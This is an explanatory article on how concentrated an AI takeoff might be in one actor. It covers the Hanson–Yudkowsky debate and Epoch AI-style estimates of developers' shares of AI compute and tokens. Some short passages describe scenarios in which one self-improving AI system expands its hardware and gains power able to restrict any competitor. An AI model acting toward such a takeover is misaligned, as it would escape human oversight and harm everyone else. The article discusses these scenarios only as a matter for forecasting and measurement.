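# Measuring how concentrated an AI takeoff is in one actor

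## What does it mean for an AI takeoff to be local?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or begins to sharply accelerate its own development. A takeoff is local if one company, project or state makes nearly all the gains and pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. It is global if many actors advance together, trading with one another and copying each other's work. An actual takeoff would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Determining where requires a measure such as chips, output, income, or how many months ahead the leader is.

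The idea of a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast this as a question of whether an AI that invests its abilities in improving itself would get enough back to keep going. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled this feedback loop with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers, so that only the software improves, and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated cases. The figure does not show whether one laboratory or many would make these gains.

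### Who gains, how fast, and how smoothly

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out two ways of defining a takeoff's speed, meaning how long the change takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards.

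Progress is continuous if it follows its earlier trend rather than jumping off it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a deliberately simplified example. A developer gives a language model ten times the computing power, and its score on a test rises from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. But the new model can plan over a year where the old one could plan over a day, so its economic usefulness jumps even though its test score does not.

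Locality is about who makes the gains. Suppose that every laboratory in the world obtained the same AI researcher on the same morning and each began to work ten times faster. The takeoff would be fast and abrupt, yet global, because nobody would have moved ahead of anyone else. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows for something close to this: even in an intelligence explosion, all projects might accelerate uniformly. The post's summary of four positions, which is the project's own reading of what people have argued in public, keeps the questions apart:

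| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI progress feed on itself until growth is nearly vertical? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a separate sudden jump around human level? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast does the economy then grow? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | It doubles in weeks to months | It doubles in years or longer |
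| Do many comparably powerful systems share the abilities? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether it would be concentrated in one actor. The economist Robin Hanson expects the economy to double in weeks or months without any one project dominating it.

The last row corresponds to a part of the model labelled "HLMI is Distributed". HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or can quickly learn to. This part of the model is probably the cleanest attempt to isolate locality, but it has only two settings. A "no" covers both a world with one leading system and a world with a few, which are very different. The answer also isn't independent of the others. According to the post, a sudden jump makes concentration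 highly likely, since one project will presumably get there first, and a fast takeoff should favour leaders, because AI research would speed up more than the society trying to catch up with it. Smooth progress can also leave few leaders if the fixed costs of building such systems are high.

Several other definitions touch on the same dimension under other names. Kaj Sotala distinguishes "individual" from "collective" takeoff, and others distinguish "unipolar" from "multipolar" outcomes, with roughly the same contrast in mind. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to arrive as many specialised services, treats self-improvement as a continuum rather than a yes-or-no question, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. Tobias Baumann proposes tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. This share is measurable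 in principle, but it counts all AI together, so it would be the same whether one firm or a thousand ran the systems.

### The debate of 2008

The contrast between local and global takeoff took shape in a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's summary page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the blog posts under the same title. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.

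Hanson first imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. A few days later, in a post called "Friendliness Factors", he listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when competitors have unequal resources, when past wins make the next win easier, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when they need each other's inputs. He thought farming and industry had produced much less lopsided results than the origin of life, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. Yudkowsky commented that the post's title was needlessly confusing and should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

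Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson described the scenario as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that description, since he expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point and a much smaller leap after it. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. The argument did depend on the gains staying with one system.

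Yudkowsky thought each AI's improvements would remain its own because AIs of different designs could hardly trade what they had learned. A new program could learn from raw data more easily than it could import another program's finished knowledge. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to Hanson, while warning that he might have it wrong, in which many specialised AIs trade skills and grow together, though none could do so alone. Hanson's deeper reason for expecting shared growth was that innovation draws on a whole world of suppliers and users. Yudkowsky's evidence came from the AI field of 2008 and is out of date. Developers now release trained models for anyone to download, which is the kind of trade in finished knowledge he could not find.

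### Yudkowsky's two extremes

In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the question by asking why, if knowledge brings increasing returns, the leading country is not vastly ahead of the runner-up. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia, because it could easily import what others already knew. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic innovations never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether a lead grows or shrinks therefore depends on whether the improvements spread.

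From this he drew two scenarios, which he called "extremely local" and "extremely global":

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between AIs | Designs differ too much for AIs to share what they learn | Designs are similar, and AIs freely trade knowledge and code |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little of their research | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
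| Number of projects | Relatively few leaders | Very many |
| Source of improvement | An algorithm that no other project has, then the AI's own work on itself | The world economy of AIs, and published research |
| Growth in size | One system expands onto more hardware and keeps a single set of goals | Large systems split into parts with goals of their own |
| Leads | A late spike in ability turns a small lead into a gulf | Laggards catch up cheaply and leads stay small |
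| End state | One power able to restrict any competitor | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

Neither column contains a threshold. In the local list, a competitor is "only seven days behind", and in the global list, nobody can solve 90% of a hard scientific problem before somebody else can solve 88% of it. Both figures are illustrations, and they measure different things, time and the fraction of a problem solved. The seven days are the gap before the spike in ability, so a one-week lead is compatible with the most local outcome on the list. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, describes an outcome and also has no number attached.

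Yudkowsky also warned that the dimensions "could potentially fail to be correlated". For example, three secretive projects with similar designs would fit part of each column, as would a crowded field in which one entrant has a private algorithm. He thought one factor could override the rest. If a simple trick delivered superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no runner-up would find it in those five seconds, however open the field had been. He leaned towards the local outcome because he expected large returns on self-improvement, though the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. Someone who expects modest returns can't settle the question this way and must look at each dimension separately.

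### What a measure has to fix

A number for locality depends on five choices, and two people who make them differently can both be right while naming different leaders.

One choice is whether to count a laboratory, its parent company, an alliance of firms, or a state as the actor. Wider units have larger shares almost automatically, but a combined share is informative only if the members can act together. A country with five rival laboratories may hold most of the world's AI chips even though the takeoff is fairly global. The share also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. A laboratory that rents all its chips from a cloud company has a share of zero as an owner and perhaps a very large one as a user.

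Another is the quantity, which takes a few terms to explain. AI compute is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak rate at which one H100, an Nvidia chip, performs arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that peak rate counts as two H100e, regardless of its memory speed or how often it sits idle. Developers use compute to train models, run experiments, and do inference, which means running a finished model to produce output. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word.

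The candidate measures are these:

- An actor's share of AI compute is its portion of the world's capacity to train and run models.
- Its share of tokens is its portion of the text that AI systems process for users.
- Its share of AI cognitive labor is its portion of the useful mental work that AI systems do, in some unit that allows comparison with human work.
- Its share of economic output is its portion of what the world, or a country, produces.
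- Its capability lead is the time, usually in months, that the next-best actor needs to match what it can do now.
- Its dependence on outsiders is the extent to which its progress rests on other people's chips, money, research and customers.

These measures can diverge even more in a takeoff than in ordinary times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a rapid acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before much deployment in the economy. Output and tokens sold would then barely change while the lead in capability grew.

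Measuring concentration requires choosing a comparison group as well as a quantity. A frontier developer's share of the chips held by frontier developers is larger than its share of all AI chips. A lead in months also needs a comparator, and the choice can reverse the result. In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a list of factors, one of which was that as competitors multiply, the best exceeds the second best by less and the average by more. New entrants would thus make the same field look more global when the leader is compared with the runner-up and more local when it is compared with the typical firm. A takeoff that is global among AIs also need not include people, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, new cognitive algorithms do not transfer easily to human brains.

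The result also depends on the date of measurement. If one actor's ability spikes late, as in the extremely local scenario, a measurement from the month before could show near parity. A measurement from before the takeoff describes the starting positions, and how fast others catch up matters as much as the size of the gap.

Finally, a share can refer to the existing stock or to new additions. An actor might have 10% of the world's AI compute but obtain 40% of all new chips. If *s* is its share of the existing stock, *f* its share of the additions, and *g* the size of those additions relative to the stock, its new share is (*s* + *f* × *g*) / (1 + *g*). When the world's stock doubles, *g* is 1 and the actor's share rises from 10% to 25%. A second doubling on the same terms raises it to 32.5%. If compute doubles every year, the share of additions soon becomes a better guide to the balance of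 power than the share of the stock, whereas the old stock dominates for a long time if doubling takes a decade.

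## What share of the world's AI compute does one actor hold?

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, with roughly a tenth of the world's supply. Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter. Both figures are estimates, because companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have. The research institute Epoch AI has done most of the public work on these estimates. It counts the chips that manufacturers have sold, works out who owns them, and separately estimates how many the leading developers use.

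### From chip sales to owners

The count starts with manufacturers' accounts, such as the $102.3 billion of compute revenue that Nvidia reported for the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Epoch AI splits such totals by chip type, using the company's comments to investors, and divides by the price of each type to estimate the number of chips. It then converts the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e). A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Most of its estimates have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two. The total includes delivered chips that are not yet switched on and old chips that have been retired, though the stock grows so fast that retirements hardly matter.

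Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then assigns the chips to companies, using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Chips that a laboratory rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's.

A Monte Carlo method is used to estimate the uncertainty. Each uncertain input gets a range of values. A program draws one value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median result is the headline figure, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

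At the end of 2025, Google owned AI chips with the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly 25% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, provided almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

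Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has fallen over time. This figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. That is about half a percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, so smuggling would have to be many times larger to raise the Chinese share much.

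If the actor is a state, the United States has by far the largest share. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is located there. This is not the same as the hyperscalers' 71% share, because those companies also run data centers abroad and many smaller American companies own chips. Neither figure is one actor's share, because the owners of the compute don't act as a single group.

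### From power and spending to chips in use

Ownership is a poor guide to which developer can use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Epoch therefore estimates use separately from ownership, with a different method for each developer.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from these figures. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip types as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million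 H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. H100s account for 60% of the total power those chips draw, so the estimate is that OpenAI added 60 megawatts of H100s, or 40,000 chips.

Epoch's median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, after allowing for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a 10% chance that they include cooling and other building loads. A check based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 H100e based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

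Dividing an actor's spending by the cost of renting a chip gives the number of chips it can rent. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was spending about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, when an H100e cost it about $1.95 an hour to rent. A year has 8,760 hours, so one H100e cost about $17,000 a year, and Anthropic could rent roughly 209,000 of them.

The main evidence on Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI is a rival and may be biased, Epoch uses a wider interval. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, for a total of about 1.19 million H100e. Reported spending suggests a lower total. Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing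 in 2025, but by the memo's figures it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic's cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, could explain the gap. An Amazon campus in Indiana, which probably only Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100e, which sets a rough lower bound.

The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is much less certain. Epoch estimates that only 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its computing for machine learning served the cloud business. Epoch estimates that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run its Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half, but says that both percentages involve guesswork. DeepMind would then have used 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Epoch uses a similar method for Meta, assuming that about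 half of Meta's chips serve its AI laboratory and the rest mainly select posts and advertisements. The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, comes mostly from two data-center sites near Memphis, about which the company has published a good deal.

The December 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). The share column divides each median by 16 million H100e, one estimate of the compute running worldwide that December.

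| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Its own disclosures of power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google's chips, times a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta's chips, times a guessed share |
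| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | Data on its own sites |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is small, and DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so either could have been ahead. Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI. Epoch AI's figure for SpaceXAI differs slightly between publications. Epoch's documentation gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

Companies rank very differently by the compute they own than by the compute they use. Google owns the most, a quarter of the world's compute, though its laboratory used only about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Any control a developer loses by renting its compute counts as part of its dependence on outsiders.

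### A share of what total?

The share also depends on the world total, which is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but customers had not installed all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates running compute as the total sold some months earlier. That gives about 16 million H100e running with a one-quarter delay and about 12 million with a two-quarter delay. OpenAI's 1.74 million is therefore 9% of the compute sold, 11% of the compute running with the one-quarter delay, and 15% with the two-quarter delay.

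A six-month delay makes such a difference because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so sales from the second half of the year made up about 40% of everything ever sold. The length of the delay is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and use in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

The 9% share is too low because OpenAI's figure counts only running capacity, while the total also includes capacity that isn't running. Combining the 90% interval for OpenAI with the two totals for running capacity gives a share of 8% to 18%.

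The medians for all five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. Epoch AI thought in May that the five probably had under half. That is still reasonable, because the 51% doesn't account for a longer delay also reducing the number of chips running at Google and Meta. The rest went to other users, including smaller AI companies, anyone running models that developers have released for download, and companies using AI for images, biology, robotics or advertising.

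Estimates of the world total also change between editions. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, but Epoch later used 20 million for the end of 2025. The newer total probably includes another quarter of sales. A share is reliable only if its numerator and world total refer to the same date and to chips in the same condition.

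A lab's share also depends on whether to count the chips that a cloud company uses to run the lab's models for the cloud company's own customers. Epoch AI includes the chips that Amazon and Google use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them and probably excludes them from its power figures. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total, raising its share of 16 million from 11% to as much as about 14%. It's debatable whether they belong in the total, because OpenAI can't reassign them to research.

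### Shares of new compute

OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, an increase of nearly 1.4 million. Over the same year, manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e, raising the world's total from under 7 million to 20 million. OpenAI therefore got about 10% of the new compute, up from the 6% of world compute it held at the start of the year. Anthropic got another 7% of the new compute. All these shares would be somewhat larger if we counted only running chips.

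An actor's share rises whenever its compute grows faster than the world's. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading laboratories that together hold 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world's triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

This takes a growing share of new chips:

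| | Joint share of the stock at year end | Joint share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | |
| Year 1 | 27% | 30% |
| Year 2 | 36% | 40% |
| Year 3 | 47% | 53% |
| Year 4 | 63% | 71% |
| Year 5 | 84% | 95% |

To see how the last column is calculated, suppose the world's stock starts at 100 units. It grows to 300 in the first year, so manufacturers add 200. The laboratories go from 20 units to 80, so they take 60 of the 200 new units, or 30%. Each year, they need a share of new compute equal to 1.5 times their share of the existing stock at the start of that year. In the sixth year they would need 126% of all new compute, so the growth rates can't last.

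Epoch AI finds a similar limit by looking at spending. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Quadrupling it every year would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Epoch therefore expects the laboratories to slow down, to dominate the industry, or both. If growth is spread across four or five developers instead of two, they reach this limit sooner, but none ends up with most of the compute.

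In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*) that OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking about a third of the compute coming online that year. He later put the figure at about 30%. He expected their share to be 40% to 50% in 2027. He measures compute in watts, whereas Epoch uses H100e.

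His numbers are roughly consistent with one another. He expected the world to add about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, and he expected each company to start the year with 2 GW or a little less and end it with more than 5. If each ends at 6 GW, together they add 8 or 9 GW, a bit under 30% of the new capacity. If each ends at 5 GW, their share is closer to 20%.

The claim about 2028 is harder to support. Patel expected additions of 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, and he agreed that this would bring the world to more than 200 GW. If the two companies take 30%, 45% and 50% of the additions in the three years through 2028, they would have about 70 GW, or 35% of the total. Patel's argument that they would control most of the usable compute relies on recent purchases counting for more, because newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

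Better chips can raise the companies' share of the world's AI compute only so much. Their share of the total is an average of their shares of the compute added each year, so if they never take more than half of the new compute, and their chips are no better than everyone else's, they can't hold more than half of the total. To hold a majority by the end of 2028, they would have to take well over half of that year's additions. Patel thought they would have to take 70% to 80% of those additions to reach 100 GW together, which he called a very aggressive goal.

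The disagreement is largely about prices. Patel said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from compute that typically costs $10 million to $15 million. A company with such margins can outbid almost anyone. But he noted that practically anyone can make money at current prices by running a downloadable model, so chip owners have other uses for their chips. Google, Meta and Amazon might not want to sell that much capacity. To take 70% of new compute, the two laboratories might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. They could afford this only if they kept releasing models that are clearly better than the competition, and Patel pointed out that safety concerns were already holding back their best ones.

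### What is known about 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute for the end of 2026, but it has gathered partial evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 spending. Some outside forecasts that Epoch collected put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by December. After allowing for more efficient chips, Epoch took those forecasts to mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in compute.

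Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's IPO filing shows much the same trend. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), compute cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The filing has no figures in gigawatts and doesn't break the chips down by type.

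Compute use doesn't always change in proportion to spending. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, Epoch AI noted in May, so some of the extra money bought no additional capacity. Anthropic may also be paying a large premium for the chips it rents from SpaceX.

SpaceX's fleet had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX had rented Anthropic one of its two sites, which had about 280,000 H100e, and part of the other, leaving about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Another 280,000 were due to go to Google from October. One such contract can make an actor's share of compute use differ from its share of ownership within weeks.

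If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's triples, their joint share of running compute will rise from about 18% to about 24%. But the world's compute may more than triple. Epoch's estimate assumes that hyperscalers' capital spending grows at about 70% a year, and Understanding AI reports that the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Compute may have grown more slowly than spending, since not all of the money goes to chips and chips may have become more expensive. If the world's compute also quadrupled, the two companies' share would stay at about 18%.

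### What a compute share leaves out

H100e measures only a chip's peak arithmetic rate, which can differ from the work the chip does in practice. Epoch AI also doesn't estimate how often developers leave rented chips idle. Chips also differ a lot between countries. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that 50 GW of mostly Chinese-made chips in 2029 might be worth only 20 GW of American ones. H100e corrects for part of this difference, since weaker chips have lower peak rates.

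Developers also differ in how much they get out of the same chips. According to Patel, the leading Chinese laboratories other than ByteDance's have 100 to 200 megawatts each, 2% to 4% of the 5 GW he expected Anthropic to have by the end of 2026. He thought their released models were not far behind, considering how little compute they have. One reason is that making a frontier model takes only a fraction of a big laboratory's fleet. He estimated that the main training run of Anthropic's Mythos model used under 200 megawatts for about two months. A developer with a small share of the world's compute could still do a run of that size, but it would have much less left over for experiments and customers. Patel expected this to matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

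An actor's share of compute also doesn't show what the compute is for, since one H100e counts the same whether it is used to design a new model, answer a customer or pick an advertisement. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, and this split matters a great deal for measuring AI cognitive labor. At DeepMind and Meta, it is unclear even where the lab ends, because their researchers may also work on search, advertising or other products.

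Some compute is hard to see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, which leaves out Chinese laboratories working near the frontier. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are listed under the names of foreign cloud companies, and the internal AI projects of Microsoft and Amazon may be larger than outsiders can tell. Still, a project that could dominate a takeoff would be difficult to hide. Total sales are hard to conceal because the biggest chip designers publish their revenue. The final owner is easier to hide, and about a quarter of the world's AI compute belongs to companies other than the five hyperscalers and the Chinese buyers, including well-known ones such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. A secret project with a million H100e would use only 5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but it would rank with Anthropic or Meta's laboratory among the largest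 users in the world.

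## What share of the world's AI tokens does one provider serve?

Google probably processed about a quarter of the world's AI tokens in spring 2026. That figure is Google's own count divided by one outside estimate of the world total, and both numbers combine tokens from very different kinds of work.

Tokens look like the most direct measure of how much AI a provider has deployed. A compute share measures capacity, some of which goes to research or sits idle, while a token count measures the text that models processed and generated for someone. Providers have to count tokens to bill for them, so outsiders don't need to infer the number from power and spending, as they do for chips. The count also doesn't depend on who owns the hardware.

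### What the companies report

Google publishes the most data on how many tokens it serves. Its widest count covers all its services, from the AI summaries in search results to the models that other companies use through its API, the interface that lets their software send requests to a model. AllMind AI's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* puts this total at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), up from 480 trillion about a year earlier. Chrome Unboxed, a site that follows Google's products, reported 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025. The 3.2 quadrillion figure agrees with the 1.2 billion tokens a second that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) attributes to Google in May 2026.

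Google also reports a narrower count every quarter, covering only the tokens its own models process through "direct API use by our customers". Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gave a figure of more than 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at about 22 billion (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

A similar API figure exists for OpenAI, but only second-hand. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* reports that OpenAI's API went from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in roughly five months. OpenAI gave the first number at its developer conference in October 2025, so the second probably dates from around March 2026. Neither includes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a recap of its latest developer conference, claims 1.2 billion users, but user counts don't convert into tokens, because one person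 may ask a question a week while another runs coding agents all day.

Microsoft's figure is a count of large customers, more than 250 of which it expected to process over a trillion tokens each in a year, according to the investor Tunguz. That implies a minimum of 250 trillion tokens a year, but the true total is probably many times larger. For Google, a minimum calculated the same way is far below the estimated total. Pichai said that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the past year, and that more than 2,000 had each processed over 100 billion. Together these customers account for at least about 650 trillion tokens, but Google's API handled something like 7 quadrillion over the same year, judging by its quarterly rates.

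| Company | What the count covers | Date | As reported | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All services | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 trillion |
| Google | All services | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 105 trillion |
| Google | API, own models | April 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 23 trillion |
| Google | API, own models | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 32 trillion |
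| OpenAI | API only | About March 2026 | 15 billion a minute | 22 trillion |
| Microsoft | Customers above a trillion tokens a year | Early 2026 | More than 250 customers | At least 0.7 trillion |

The table includes only American companies and leaves out Anthropic. It can't show which provider serves the most tokens worldwide, because ByteDance and other Chinese providers serve a very large domestic market.

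How Google compares with OpenAI depends on which services are counted. In spring 2026, Google's API was handling 23 trillion tokens a day and OpenAI's 22 trillion. Google's total across all its services was nearly five times OpenAI's API volume, but that comparison leaves out ChatGPT, OpenAI's most popular product.

Confusing units of time also causes mistakes. Tunguz gives Google's API volume at the start of 2026 as an annualized run rate of over 430 trillion tokens. But Google's rate of over 10 billion tokens a minute comes to over 430 trillion a month, or over 5 quadrillion a year.

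### Why the counts don't add up to a market share

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together serve 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Google's 105 trillion a day is 24% of that, and OpenAI's API accounts for 5%, not counting ChatGPT. These percentages aren't very meaningful, because a token isn't even roughly the same thing everywhere.

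The biggest difference is between input tokens, which a model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Epoch AI thinks Google's total of 1.2 billion tokens a second very likely counts both. That total would include about 130 million output tokens if Google's models read 8 tokens for every one they write. It would include 46 million at 25 to 1, which is typical of coding agents, and only 9 million at 128 to 1, a plausible ratio for long agent sessions.

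Agents inflate the input count because they typically resend the whole session to the model at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, then takes 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. The session contains 70,000 tokens of distinct text. But the model receives 20,000 tokens at the first step, 21,000 at the second, and so on, for a total of 2.2 million input tokens, more than 30 times the distinct text. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by storing (caching) their calculations, and they charge much less for cached tokens. SemiAnalysis describes the reuse in agents' requests as extremely high. A provider that counts cached tokens will therefore appear far larger than one that doesn't, even if they do the same work.

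Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, most of which users never see. Including these hidden tokens can make a company's published total much larger, especially for difficult questions. Developers also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The same page might be 500 tokens for one model and 600 for another, so the second provider would report 20% more tokens.

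Tokens from small and large models also count equally. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. It estimates that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If every Opus customer switched to Kimi and kept spending the same amount, they would use five times as many tokens. A provider of cheap, short answers can therefore have a huge share of tokens without a large share of spending or of useful work, which has to be measured in a different unit. This probably matters most for Google, which answers an enormous number of searches and, according to Pichai, has "tons of demand" for its small Gemini Flash models.

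As with compute, it's unclear whom to credit when cloud companies sell a laboratory's models. A token that Claude generates on Google's cloud could be counted in Anthropic's total, Google's, both or neither. Alphabet's API figure avoids this problem by counting only Google's own models, but its count of customers above a trillion tokens may include use of other companies' models. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies sold roughly $1 billion of Claude use in 2025, or 20% to 25% of all revenue from running Anthropic's models. If tokens cost about the same everywhere, a similar share of Claude's paid tokens went through other companies' clouds.

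Nobody counts the tokens from models that people run on their own machines. Pichai said that users had downloaded Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run on a personal device, more than 900 million times. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since a company that downloads a model once might use it far more than a test server that downloads it a hundred times.

Public totals may also leave out a company's own use. Epoch AI cites a figure of 60 trillion tokens used in a month by Meta's 85,000 employees. That is 2 trillion a day, almost a tenth of OpenAI's API volume.

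### OpenRouter as a substitute

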